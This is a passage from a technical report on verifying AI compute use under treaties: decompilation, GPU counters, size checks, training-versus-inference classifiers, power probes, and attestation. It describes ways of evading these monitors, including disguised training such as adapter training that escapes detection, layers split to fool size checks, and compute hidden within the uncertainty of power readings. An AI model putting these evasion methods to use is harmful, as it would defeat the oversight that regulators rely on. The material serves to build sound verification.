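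Instead of a trained classifier, the decompiler NeuroDeX uses tensor shapes and a language model that reads the code. TVM's functions check tensor shapes before they start, comparing them with sizes stored in the code as constants. In one example, a function compares its input's dimensions with 1, 28, 28, 28 and 4, and its output's dimensions with 1, 112, 28 and 28. Since 28 × 4 = 112, NeuroDeX can infer that the function only rearranges the data of a 112-channel tensor, from 28 groups of four channels to a layout without groups.

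Shapes are enough to identify such rearrangements, as well as convolutions and matrix multiplications. For other functions, shapes narrow the choice, and the language model picks from the remaining candidates. NeuroDeX named 99.22% of operations correctly in TVM programs and 97.62% in Glow programs. After the team corrected the errors, all the models recovered from 88 ordinary programs gave the right results.

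Eight programs with quantised weights were harder. The recovered models averaged 72% top-1 accuracy, which counts only a model's first guess, and 86% top-5 accuracy. In these cases NeuroDeX estimates the original weights from a small amount of training data, so the copy behaves similarly but doesn't have exactly the same weights.

Li and colleagues also tried a much less demanding approach. They calculated what share of each function's code consisted of additions, multiplications and so on, and found that these shares overlapped heavily between different kinds of operation. This suggests that operations would be hard to identify from simple counts of arithmetic.

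### Why GPU code is harder

NeuroDeX targets programs on phones and other edge devices, not data-centre GPUs. Liu and colleagues had left out GPUs because there were no disassemblers for them or tools for observing a running kernel, and because compilers couldn't yet produce standalone GPU programs.

The first of these obstacles is now smaller. Finn's account of a kernel launch relies on a readable listing of the kernel's SASS instructions, and *Xtrace* (2026) describes how to trace what happens inside a kernel by inserting extra instructions into its compiled code.

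The other, more basic obstacle is that on a GPU the model isn't in one program file. The kernels contain the arithmetic, the host computer's software sets the order of launches, and the weights are in GPU memory at addresses that the kernels receive as parameters. A decompiler would have to combine all of these. It also couldn't rely on the shape checks that NeuroDeX reads, since a GPU kernel may receive its sizes as unlabelled integers, as Finn's did.

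It is much easier to work out what a kernel does when the software is known. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) examines a common set of programs for running language models: vLLM, the FlashAttention-3 kernels and NVIDIA's matrix library. It assigns each kernel a role in the model and then measures that kernel's performance counters. Assigning the roles depends on knowing the software, so a verifier couldn't do the same with kernels that an operator keeps in-house.

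### What the counters measure

Performance counters record what the hardware did, so an engineer can use them without reading machine code. According to *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (2026), each streaming multiprocessor, shared-cache slice and memory channel in an NVIDIA GPU has its own counters. The engineer requests a metric, such as bytes loaded from memory, and NVPerf, a closed-source NVIDIA library, determines which hardware events to count and how to configure the counters.

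NVIDIA's profilers report only totals for the whole chip, which can hide a model's structure. In the mixture-of-experts kernel that Cursor uses, some multiprocessors move tokens between chips while the rest run the experts. Readings for each multiprocessor should show this split, but a total would mix the two groups. *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* introduces UnitSight, a tool that recovers the reading for each multiprocessor.

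*Optimas* (2026) collects more than 1,200 counters with Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's kernel profiler, and notes that their names are often cryptic. According to *KEET* (2026), the profiler runs each kernel several times and gathers different metrics on each pass. Repeated runs are fine for an engineer tuning one kernel, but they add a lot of overhead to continuous monitoring.

### Wave: from counters to a claim about size

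*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses counters to test a claim about a model's size without reading its weights. Its code repository, sept-usc/Wave, describes two uses. One is to enforce a minimum size, because a cloud service might sell access to a large model and quietly run a smaller one. The other is to enforce a maximum size, which is closer to a treaty limit.

The repository's experiments measure the arithmetic in matrix-multiplication kernels and the bytes that the query, key and value multiplications load. The query multiplication from earlier shows how two such readings can pin down a model's dimensions. Let the vectors have d numbers, let b conversations run together, and let each weight take two bytes. Generating one token for each conversation then takes

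F = 2bd² operations and L ≈ 2d² bytes of loaded data.

The formula for L omits the input X, which is tiny here because it has only one row per conversation. Dividing the first equation by the second gives b = F/L, and the second equation gives d = √(L/2). If the counters show 2.15 billion operations and 33.5 million bytes, then b is 64 and d is 4,096.

The operation count alone would not identify the model, because a model with vectors of 8,192 numbers processing 16 conversations also performs 2.15 billion operations in this step. That model loads 134 million bytes, though, so the number of bytes loaded distinguishes the two.

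The equations still depend on the number format. If the larger model stored its weights in 4 bits, its matrix would also take 33.5 million bytes and both readings would match the smaller model's. A verifier would therefore have to learn the format from another source.

Padding can also mislead a verifier. When X has only a few rows, the software may add empty ones to suit the hardware. With 64-row tiles, a verifier who counted tile instructions could mistake ten conversations for 64. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* mentions a kernel that pads X to multiples of 8 rows instead of 64.

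To get from one matrix to a whole model, the verifier has to find the repeating layers. The simple transformer described earlier typically has 12d² weights per layer, so if d = 4,096 and the layer pattern repeats 32 times, the model has about 6.4 billion weights.

The repository's test for a minimum size uses models from the GPT-2, Llama and Qwen families on the RTX 4090, RTX 5080 and H100 GPUs. Each run generates two tokens. The first comes from processing the prompt, and the verification uses the second. The software then looks for a "solution". Judging by the expected results, this is a model that would violate the claim and still fit the measured counters.

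sept-usc sets the claims 25% below and 25% above the real size. The table applies this to the model with 6.4 billion weights, if size means the number of weights.

| Claim | Is it true? | Correct result | Error if the result is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 4.8 billion weights | Yes | No solution | False positive |
| At least 8.1 billion weights | No | Solution | False negative |
| At most 4.8 billion weights | No | Solution | False negative |
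| At most 8.1 billion weights | Yes | No solution | False positive |

A false positive means accusing an honest operator. In the test of a maximum size, this can happen only when the real model is well below the stated limit. The data for this test also include models whose layers the team deliberately split up to escape detection.

The available accuracy figures for Wave are second-hand. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that Wave reads 24 counters per kernel and is 87–93% accurate, but does not break this down by GPU. Wave's repository has data and scripts for each GPU, but its guide gives no accuracy, false-positive rate or overhead. It is also unclear what the percentage measures, because Rahman and Tajdari describe Wave as telling families of inference workloads apart, while the repository's tests check claims about size.

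If the figure applies to size claims, and Wave is wrong equally often about honest and dishonest operators, 1,000 checks on honest operators would produce 70 to 130 false accusations. So a verifier would need a second method to confirm each alarm. The 25% margins also don't show how well Wave would detect a smaller cheat, such as a model 10% below its claimed size.

Rahman and Tajdari put Wave's overhead at 1,200–5,300%, so a one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes. They attribute this to Nsight Compute, which NVIDIA designed for debugging kernels, not for monitoring them in production. The repository includes overhead measurements with a single timing metric and with Wave's full set of metrics, which should separate the overhead of running the profiler from that of collecting many counters.

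A verifier might accept this overhead for spot checks. If it profiled one request in a thousand, the average overhead would be roughly 1–5% of computing time. Spot checks work when the software behaves the same way whether or not someone is profiling it.

### Recognising software across many GPUs

A verifier could skip the model's structure and check only whether a chip is running software the verifier has seen before. *Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) does something similar to let chip designers learn how customers use GPUs without learning what any particular customer runs. The paper describes the same obstacle that a verifier faces, which is that the driver receives only a stream of kernels with no reliable name for the application.

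Penrose identifies each kernel by a hash of its compiled code, so renaming a kernel makes no difference. It then builds a fingerprint from the order of launches:

1. The user's computer records a fixed number of launches and lists every run of eight consecutive kernels.
2. It hashes each run of eight in 100 different ways and keeps the smallest result of each.
3. A server compares these 100 numbers with those of sequences it already has. The share that match estimates how many runs of eight the sequences have in common, and above 85% the server treats them as the same application.

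Suppose a model repeats the same layer many times, and the layer launches 20 different kernels. The sequence contains only 20 distinct runs of eight kernels. A model with 32 layers and a model with 64 would have nearly identical fingerprints if they used the same kernels, so the fingerprint is a poor guide to the model's size. But replacing one kernel in the layer changes 8 of the 20 runs. The old and new versions share 12 of their 28 distinct runs, or 43%, and the server would treat the new version as a different application. An update that recompiled every kernel could change all the hashes at once.

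Performance data travel separately. Each computer encrypts its counts with the Paillier scheme, in which multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum. One server can therefore add up counts from thousands of users without being able to read them, and the chip designer, who holds the key, decrypts only the totals. The data pass through the Tor network, which hides where they came from. These protections work only if the two servers follow the protocol and don't collude.

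Sampling keeps the cost low. McDougall and colleagues put the slowdown from comprehensive profiling at 2 to 10 times, so Penrose measures only one launch in every N and only counters that don't require running a kernel again. After u independent runs, the chance of having measured a particular launch at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵘ.

With N = 100 and 1,000 runs, this is above 99.99%. In a simulation of 100,000 GPUs, based on measurements of 154 applications on 32 real GPUs, Penrose covered over 99% of applications within eight hours, with an average slowdown of 0.045%. Covering an application means gathering data on it, so the 99% figure is not an accuracy rate for identifying unknown workloads.

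The method relies on many users running the same popular applications. A large training run instead has one company running its own software, although sampling is easier because thousands of chips launch the same kernels repeatedly. The privacy protections would also hinder a verifier, because users choose whether to take part and nobody can trace a result to an operator. A treaty monitor could use the same fingerprints and sampling, but it would have to give up the anonymity.

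### What each reading discloses

The most informative readings are also the most dangerous to share. A decompiler such as BTD returns a working copy of the model, which would settle nearly any question about the model's identity but would harm the operator as much as handing over the weights. Liu and colleagues show that the recovered model also helps an attacker construct inputs that fool the original.

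Kernels and counters reveal less about a model's weights than about its architecture. According to Computer Architecture Today, a blog for computer-architecture researchers, attackers have repeatedly inferred models' architectures from side channels (indirect signals such as timing or power), but no side channel offers a scalable way to recover the weights of a model with billions of them. Counters are a more direct source, but they too record the amount of work done, not the numbers being processed. A model's architecture can still be a trade secret, as can the hand-written kernels that make a company's training cheaper than its competitors'.

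| Output | What it tells the verifier | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Decompiled model with weights | Operations, shapes, order, weights | The whole model |
| Kernel code and launch order | Operations and how the software combines them | Custom kernels and much of the architecture |
| Counters for each kernel | Matrix sizes, number of layers, conversations in progress | Architecture and how busy the service is |
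| Yes-or-no answer about size | Whether the model is over or under a limit | Little from one answer |
| Match with a known fingerprint | Whether the chip runs software the verifier has on file | The operator's choice of software |
| Encrypted totals from many users | How common an application is | Very little about one operator |

The entry for yes-or-no answers holds only if the number of questions is limited. Suppose the verifier knows that a model has between 1 billion and 1 trillion weights. About 31 steps of 25% cover that range, so five well-chosen questions would find the size to within about 25%, and each would look harmless on its own. A treaty could prevent this by allowing the verifier to test only one claim, fixed in advance. It would also have to keep the raw counters away from the verifier, who could otherwise work out the size from them.

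## Telling training from inference when the operator may disguise it

Counters and fingerprints are useful when the operator has no reason to interfere with them. But under a treaty, an operator might train a model it has promised not to train and disguise the work as something permitted. This is the strong semantic gap, and experiments on it have mostly been limited to detecting whether a chip is training a model.

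In a June 2026 workshop paper, Rahman and Tajdari investigated whether the monitor or the evader has the advantage. They found no earlier study that had tested this systematically.

### Nine readings, once a second

NVML, the NVIDIA Management Library, reports a GPU's status to the host computer. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of its readings once a second: how busy the processors and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic to and from the host. These readings contain no code, weights or text. Collecting them doesn't measurably slow the chip, whereas the profiler that Wave needs does.

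The team made 1,404 runs, about 117 hours of GPU time, on nine GPU models ranging from a laptop card to NVIDIA's B200 data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as physics simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The stated total of distinct workloads is 162, but the categories add up to 152 using the 19 non-AI workloads listed in the text, or 149 using the 16 listed in a table. The discrepancy should not affect accuracy, which the team calculated from runs, but it is unclear how varied the non-AI examples were.

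The classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree sorts a recording through a series of yes-or-no tests, and the forest combines their results. The team cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 quantities for each, such as the average power, how much it fluctuated and whether the fluctuations repeated regularly. The version meant for practical use first classifies the work as AI or not, and then classifies AI work as training or inference. The second step uses patterns over time rather than absolute levels of power and memory, which keeps the classifier from memorising particular models and chips.

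Telling training from inference requires patterns over time because their averages overlap. On an H100, the team tried 286 configurations of work other than training, nearly all of them inference, and calculated how many operations each performed per byte moved from memory. For 101 of them (35%), the ratio was within the range for training.

The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, detecting 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the others. These figures cover 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so they must include nearly all of the 421 runs of disguised training, although the paper presents them as results without disguise. When the team trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was above 99% whichever model was left out. But a classifier trained on a single consumer card was often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips.

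### Five rounds of disguise

Rahman and Tajdari then acted as both evader and detector. In each round they devised new disguises for training, measured how often the existing classifier detected the disguised training, and retrained the classifier on the new examples. Five rounds produced 20 kinds of disguise. In the last round, the evader could study the inner workings of the classifier from round 4.

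| Round | Kinds of disguise | Detected by a classifier trained on undisguised work | Detected by the previous round's classifier | Detected after retraining on other disguises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6–96% | – | 59–100% |
| 2 | 6 | 0–91% | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 2 | 52–60% | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | 3 | 19–100% | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | 4 | 72–100% | 71–100% | about 100% |
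| 5, informed evader | 2 | – | 6–100% | 43–87% |

After retraining on examples of a disguise, the classifier detected that disguise every time. The last column is more realistic because an operator won't supply such examples in advance. For each kind of disguise, the team trained the classifier on the other kinds and tested it on that one. The average detection rate was 95.2% over the 18 kinds that didn't use knowledge of the classifier, and 92.2% over all 20.

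An average over disguises is a poor guide for a treaty, though, because an evader will choose the disguise that works best. Five of the 20 kinds had detection rates below 90%. The lowest rate was 59% against an uninformed evader and 43% against an informed one, who was training an adapter. The 43% figure is an average over three variants.

Training spread over several chips was much easier to detect, with detection rates of at least 99.6%. This is encouraging because a large training run has to use many chips. The paper attributes the result partly to distinctive traffic between the chips. None of the nine readings directly measures the fast links between GPUs, so if this explanation is right, the classifier must have detected the traffic through its effects on those readings.

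The experiments used at most eight GPUs in one machine, and all the disguises were written in PyTorch. Rahman and Tajdari did not test custom kernels, which companies such as Cursor already use for ordinary training. They also had no examples of inference for many users at once, which is what commercial AI services normally run. So their false-positive rate may not hold for the chips a treaty monitor would most often have to clear.

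### 1,000 training chips among 100,000

A false-positive rate of 3% sounds low, but its effect depends on how rare training is. Suppose a verifier monitors 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are training. At the measured rates, one round of 30-second windows gives:

- about 990 correct alarms (98.9% of 1,000)
- about 3,030 false alarms (3.06% of 99,000).

Only about one alarm in four is correct. In the paper, 97% of the alarms were correct, but 62% of the runs there were training. If the 1,000 chips used the disguise that is detected 43% of the time, the verifier would get 430 correct alarms and the same 3,030 false ones, so seven in eight alarms would be false.

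These numbers are for a single window, and a chip has 2,880 windows in a day. Whether more windows help depends on why the classifier makes mistakes. If its errors were random, the verifier could wait until at least three of five consecutive windows looked suspicious. Kimpson (2026) uses this rule to check declared workloads in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. An honest chip would meet this condition about 0.03% of the time. False alarms would fall from 3,030 to about 27, and the verifier would still catch nearly all the undisguised training.

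The errors are unlikely to be random, however. If one company's inference software resembles training, the classifier will probably flag the same chips repeatedly. The published 3% rate doesn't show how many errors are of this kind. The location of the alarms helps a little, since a large training run occupies many connected chips for weeks, but a large inference service also runs the same software on many neighbouring chips.

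### Does training have to use more energy?

Rahman and Tajdari argue that measuring energy use gives the monitor a lasting advantage. Training takes about three times as many operations as inference on the same tokens, so it should also use about three times as much energy. An evader can move this energy use around or train less, but can't avoid it without giving up the weight updates. Rahman and Tajdari cautiously expect energy to become more important to classifiers as evaders learn to defeat the other clues.

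The factor of three is roughly right for operations, though common variations in training move it between two and four. It is less reliable for energy. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that the energy per operation of matrix multiplications on NVIDIA's A100 ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25. The number format accounted for a factor of 13.5 and the values being multiplied for a factor of 1.9.

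Even within 16-bit arithmetic, energy per operation varied by a factor of two, which could shrink the threefold difference between training and inference to a factor of 1.5. The team couldn't vary the chip's clock speed and voltage, but estimates from device physics that these contribute another factor of 1.5. In the worst case, the two factors together would remove the difference. Real workloads should vary less, because the operations that used the least energy in the experiment were multiplications of zeros.

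The more serious weakness is that an energy total, like a total of operations, is little help in telling training from inference unless the number of tokens is known. At 1.5 picojoules per operation, a training step on 2,048 tokens uses about 0.31 joules for the query matrix W, and so does inference on 6,144 tokens. A busy chip may also run close to its power limit on either task, so the extra energy that training uses per token appears as a longer job instead of a higher power reading.

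Training a model also requires updating its weights. But the update takes less than 0.1% of the operations in our example, so you can't tell from total energy whether it happened.

The energy argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion. Training takes energy, so the amount a site uses puts some limit on how much training it could have done.

### How much hidden computing fits in a power reading

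Kimpson and colleagues calculated this limit. They assume that the verifier has a perfect power meter and knows that the declared work really ran in its declared number format. The energy the meter records is

E = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + E₀,

where C₁ is the number of declared operations, C₂ the number of hidden ones, r₁ and r₂ the energy per operation of each, and E₀ the energy that the chip uses regardless of its work. The verifier knows E and C₁ but knows r₁ and E₀ only within a range. It can raise an alarm only if E is more than honest work could ever use, so the hidden work can be as large as

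C₂ = [(r₁,max − r₁,min)C₁ + (E₀,max − E₀,min)] / r₂.

In the measurements, a declared 16-bit operation uses 1.10–2.19 picojoules, a hidden operation can use as little as 0.51 picojoules, and background power varies by 41 watts. An A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the declared work takes up 42% of that capacity, or 131 trillion operations per second, its power use is uncertain by 143 watts. Adding the 41 watts of background variation gives 184 watts, enough for about 361 trillion hidden operations per second at 0.51 picojoules each. That is 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity, which is possible because the chip runs 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. This is the worst case because the power and time limits coincide when the declared work takes up 42% of capacity.

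Perhaps no real schedule can reach all these extremes at once. In a test on a real chip, the team hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest run, so the worst case is between 0.41 and 1.16.

If the verifier can rerun the declared work and measure its energy, the upper limit of the range falls from 1.16 to 0.34. If the hidden work also has to be useful, like the two pieces of a language model that Kimpson and colleagues measured, the limit falls to 0.071. A tighter estimate of the background power lowers it to 0.059. But rerunning the work helps only when the verifier knows the clock speed at which the operator ran it, and the team knows of no method for this that is ready to deploy. Without such a method, the limit stays near 1.

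The site with 10,000 H100 chips could perform 2.56 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If the same fractions applied there, a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations would take just under a month at 0.41 and between six and seven months at 0.059. The fractions come from single A100s, and the team used the chips' own energy counter as a stand-in for an outside meter, so other hardware will give different numbers.

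### A probe on the power cable

A chip's total energy use doesn't show the order in which it used the energy, but a finer recording does. NVML readings pass through the operator's software, so they are evidence against an operator only if somebody protects them from tampering. Readings from a sensor the verifier owns don't pass through that software.

Rahman and Tajdari found signs that measuring power outside the GPU can help expose disguised workloads. On a desktop computer, they compared NVML's power readings with those of an ordinary smart plug. The rest of the computer, which the GPU's own readings don't cover, drew 68–80 watts during normal AI and scientific work and 180–230 watts under four of the disguises.

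In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200, a data-centre GPU, and sampled the current about 10 million times a second in five-second recordings. The 930 recordings of undisguised work covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each in inference and three forms of training, and 25 non-AI workloads. A random forest classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on language models not in its training data. Accuracy was still 95% at about 38,000 samples a second, so a much simpler sensor might be enough.

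The most recognisable part of training was the weight update. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit the update, which would explain why the current dips briefly and then fluctuates more slowly than in the forward and backward passes before it. Such a short event is visible in a detailed recording of the current but not in a total.

They then recorded four kinds of disguised training and tested, on each kind, a classifier trained on the other three. It detected three of the kinds at least 99% of the time. For the fourth, a form of adapter training, the average detection rate was lower and much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 48–88% over the 17 models. Adding a test for the dip during the weight update raised the rate to at least 98%.

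The extra test should be treated with caution because the team built it to catch this particular disguise and didn't try it on an evader who knew about it. They also set its threshold so it would raise no false alarms on their existing recordings. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, it added false alarms, which are a serious problem when few chips are training.

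The two studies' scores are also easy to compare wrongly. Gargiulo and Kulp quote 98.2% as the telemetry classifier's average on unfamiliar disguises, but that average is 92.2%, and 98.2% is the score on the whole collection. Their own study used one chip, and each recording contained one workload running in a loop. The inference recordings included only prompt processing, so the results don't cover token generation, which takes up much of a chatbot's running time.

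### Timing puzzles when nobody trusts the chip

A probe needs physical access, and probably inspectors who return or stay on site. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) explores what a verifier could learn remotely without trusting the host computer or the GPU. The verifier sends the GPU puzzles whose answers are easy to check and measures how long the answers take. The answers arrive late if the chip is busy with other work.

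Three kinds of puzzle test the chip in different ways. Hash puzzles occupy its memory and general processors, and matrix multiplications test its tensor cores. The third kind, a long chain of steps that can't run in parallel, tests uninterrupted work. The time needed for a hash puzzle varies a lot by chance, so the verifier has to average many answers, while the time needed for the chain is more predictable.

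In the fourth test, the verifier fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data. At unpredictable times it sends a new random number, and the GPU must compute a hash from that number and the data. When the data were in the host's memory instead, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. When the team ran a 72-billion-parameter language model alongside the test, the model pushed part of the data out of the GPU's memory, which delayed the answers.

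Rahman and Tajdari cite the work of Monfared and colleagues as a way of detecting training, but its experiments measure how busy a chip is. The competing workloads were language models running inference, and Monfared and colleagues didn't test whether training would look different. They also leave false-positive and false-negative rates to later work. The tests are a considerable burden on an honest operator too. The first three run continuously and slow the operator's real work, and the memory test occupies 60 GB that the operator could otherwise use. The method seems better suited to checking a promise that certain chips will stand idle than to enforcing a rule that allows inference and forbids training.

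### Should both sides have the classifier?

Rahman and Tajdari call the informed evader of round 5 a "disaster scenario", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. The post *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, on the forum LessWrong, disagrees. It argues that mutually distrustful states will accept a detector only if both can inspect it. Every party would then receive the classifier as a condition of the agreement, so an informed evader would be the normal case.

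This objection is persuasive for a treaty between rivals, because a state accused of cheating would want to check that the accusation didn't come from a faulty or rigged classifier. It is less persuasive for a national regulator, which could keep its classifier secret, as tax authorities do with some of their audit criteria.

If the objection is right, even the 43–87% detection rate is probably too optimistic for a treaty. It was measured against an evader who had studied the previous classifier but not the retrained one, and under an open agreement the operator would receive the retrained one too. The detection rate for the classifier the evader had studied is a closer match. It ranged from 6% to 100%, depending on the disguise.

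Open designs may still work if evading them takes enough extra computing. The LessWrong author hopes that openness will lead designers to use physical signs that take real computing to fake. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the slowdown on four models and found that disguised training processed 28–69% fewer tokens per second than ordinary full training. A loss of 69% makes a job take more than three times as long, which would be a heavy burden on a run of 10²⁵ operations but matters much less for small jobs. The adapter considered earlier, for a model of 100 billion weights, needs about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, or 225 hours of H100 time at 50% utilisation. Even if disguise tripled that time, 128 chips would finish in under six hours. Adapter training, where the slowdown matters least, was also the hardest to detect in both studies. A government or group that isn't trying to make money may also accept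 the slowdown.

The post proposes a compromise in which the algorithm and the measurements are public, but the schedule and the choice of samples are secret and change regularly. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a June 2026 working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the same principle to network traffic. It proposes a system that rival states could add to existing data centres. The operator could not predict which network link the verifier would sample, or when.

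Secret sampling works well against an operator who cheats only some of the time or behaves well only when inspectors are measuring. It also makes partial detection more useful. If a classifier caught a disguise in a random 43% of windows, the chance of missing it in all ten of ten randomly chosen windows would be about 0.4%. Secret sampling adds little against a disguise that runs all the time, because an operator with a copy of the classifier could test the disguise in private until it passed in every window.

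The verifier may not need to catch every evasion. Cankaya's standard is that evasion should be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. The experiments so far come closest to meeting this standard for large training runs on many chips, where detection was nearly perfect and hiding is expensive. They are furthest from it for adapters, which take little computing to train but may still have significant consequences.

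### What the label "training" leaves open

Rahman and Tajdari say the question that matters for governance is whether or not a GPU is training a model. A correct answer leaves a lot undecided, because their examples of training include both a small image classifier that students often build as an exercise and runs on language models with 70 billion parameters.

The classifier's label doesn't show how large a training run is. The version meant for practical use ignores absolute power and memory levels, which would be among the best clues to size. A verifier could still set an upper limit by counting the flagged chips. At the peak 16-bit speed the Commission uses for an H100, 1,000 chips can perform at most 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. This limit covers the chips' combined work, and the label doesn't show whether they trained one model or twenty.

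Even a perfect classifier could miss much of the work that a rule might count as training. In the reinforcement-learning example with 1,000 chips, 900 only generate attempts, so the classifier would label their work "inference."

The label also doesn't identify the model or the purpose of the job. An operator that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests runs the same kind of job as one that trains the same model to answer them. The nine readings contain none of the text that distinguishes the two jobs, which is also why an operator might agree to share the readings.

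*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may also stop being a reliable boundary for rules, because models increasingly gain ability from inference-time computation and small adaptations. Classifiers depend on the two activities leaving different traces, and those traces may become more alike as the software for both converges.

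## Declaring the workload and checking the declaration

The operator already knows what a chip is doing, and a treaty can require the operator to declare it. The verifier then doesn't have to work it out from the outside. An operator might declare, for example, that 128 chips with listed serial numbers served one approved model with version 12 of its inference software between noon and one o'clock. The verifier would then look for evidence that the declaration is true. InkTag applies the same principle by having a guest's operating system report its page-table changes to the hypervisor.

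### Recognising a workload and checking one

The query multiplication shows why checking is easier. The sizes of its matrices don't reveal which model the chip is running. Now suppose the operator declares that the chip computed Q = XW with the weights of an approved model, and gives X, W and Q to a checking machine. The machine could repeat all 34 billion operations, but there is a shortcut. It picks a random list r of 4,096 numbers and tests whether

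Qr = X(Wr).

Computing Wr takes 16.8 million multiply-and-add operations, and the two remaining products take 8.4 million each. The total is about a thousandth of the original work. If Q contains a wrong number, the two sides will almost certainly differ, although the machine has to tolerate small rounding errors.

Checking a declaration also requires the verifier to know less. A classifier has to anticipate every disguise, and the detection rate of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier fell to 43% on a disguise it hadn't been trained on. A check needs only a description of the declared work, because anything else is undeclared. The operator also has to supply the names and labels that compilers remove, so the verifier doesn't have to reconstruct them.

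However, the shortcut requires the checking machine to have the weights and the data. Even a correct check doesn't show that the approved model was the only thing running. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), a post written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists three conditions: declarations must be accurate, the declared work must comply with the rules, and the declarations must cover all the computing that took place.

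### What a signed hash proves

A trusted execution environment (TEE), such as a confidential virtual machine, is a region of a computer that the hardware protects from the computer's own administrator. A TEE can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it has loaded.

The computer prepares this statement as it starts. Before each piece of software runs, the computer hashes it and combines the result with the contents of a protected register R:

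new R = hash(old R, hash of the next piece).

The final value depends on every piece and on their order. When the verifier asks for a report, it sends a new random number, and the hardware signs R together with that number so that the operator can't replay an old report. The chip's manufacturer certifies the signing key.

If R matches the expected value, the machine started with exactly the expected software. But R is a hash, a few dozen random-looking bytes, and nobody can tell from it alone whether the software trains a model or runs a chatbot. People can find out only if somebody has linked the hash to source code they can read.

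A reproducible build is the most direct way to link source code to the compiled file. The developer fixes the exact versions of the source code, compiler and libraries, so that anyone who repeats the build gets an identical file and therefore an identical hash. This often fails because builds pick up details of the machine that ran them. The alternative is a trusted builder, such as GitHub's automated build service, which compiles the code and signs a statement linking the source to the result. A rival state would then have to trust the builder.

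Few AI services offer either link to outsiders. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system for private inference, compares public material from three companies. Apple publishes the software images that its servers run but only part of the source code and build process, so an outsider can inspect the software but not rebuild it. Google and Anthropic publish neither. A treaty could let inspectors read the code privately, but they would see the custom kernels and serving methods that the company wants to protect. They wouldn't have to see the weights, which can stay encrypted until the machine has passed attestation.

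Even a well-understood hash can cover too little. Gloria Z reports that an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system found many weaknesses of this kind, because settings and environment variables can change a program's behaviour without changing its code. An intruder who takes over the operating system after start-up can also replace files that the computer has already measured. Two different models could also have the same hash if the hashing method doesn't fix the order of the weights, or if the software hashes them too early in the loading process.

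Accelerators have another gap. The attestation on NVIDIA's H100 covers the chip's identity and firmware but not the kernels, which arrive later from the host. To check the kernels, the verifier has to rely on the attestation of the confidential virtual machine that sends them.

The performance overhead is low. On one H100 serving an 8-billion-parameter model, a fresh joint attestation of processor and GPU took *OpenPcc*'s prototype about two seconds, and users could reuse it for several minutes. The median time to the first token rose by 6.73%, and the speed of later tokens fell by a median of 3.78%. However, the prototype accepts machines with outdated trusted firmware, but Gloria Z advises treating old versions as insecure as soon as a fix for a flaw appears.

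The largest assumption is that no one will misuse the manufacturer's keys. Anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can sign a valid report for software that never ran, even without the chip. Ordinary cloud customers worry about a dishonest cloud company and trust the chipmaker, but in a treaty the chipmaker may be based in one of the rival states.

### Checking kernels before and during a run

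Attestation can also apply to individual kernels. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE, which checks that a kernel's code is unmodified before the GPU runs it. A protected program on the host requests a checksum from the GPU and times the response. Computing the checksum keeps all the GPU's processors busy, which leaves little spare capacity for faking it.

Honeycomb, presented at the OSDI conference in 2023, instead used static validation, which analyses GPU code before launch without running it. A static check can settle narrow questions, such as whether a kernel could ever write to a given region of memory. If no approved kernel can write to the region that holds W, the kernels can't update it. The operator could still copy W elsewhere and train the copy, so the check would have to cover all the memory where weights might be.

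Code that passes these checks can still be hijacked while it runs. Researchers have shown that an oversized input can overwrite a return address in a GPU kernel's memory and send the program to a different function. Lindenmeier and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, built WarpGuard to detect this. It adds logging instructions to each kernel and compares the log with a map of permitted paths through the code. Because threads run together in groups of 32, one thread can log for its group, which makes the log up to 32 times shorter.

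WarpGuard also records every kernel launch and the place in the host program that requested it. A policy can then specify which kernels each place may launch and with how many threads. Such a policy is close to a machine-readable declaration, but in the prototype a person must compare the recorded launches with it.

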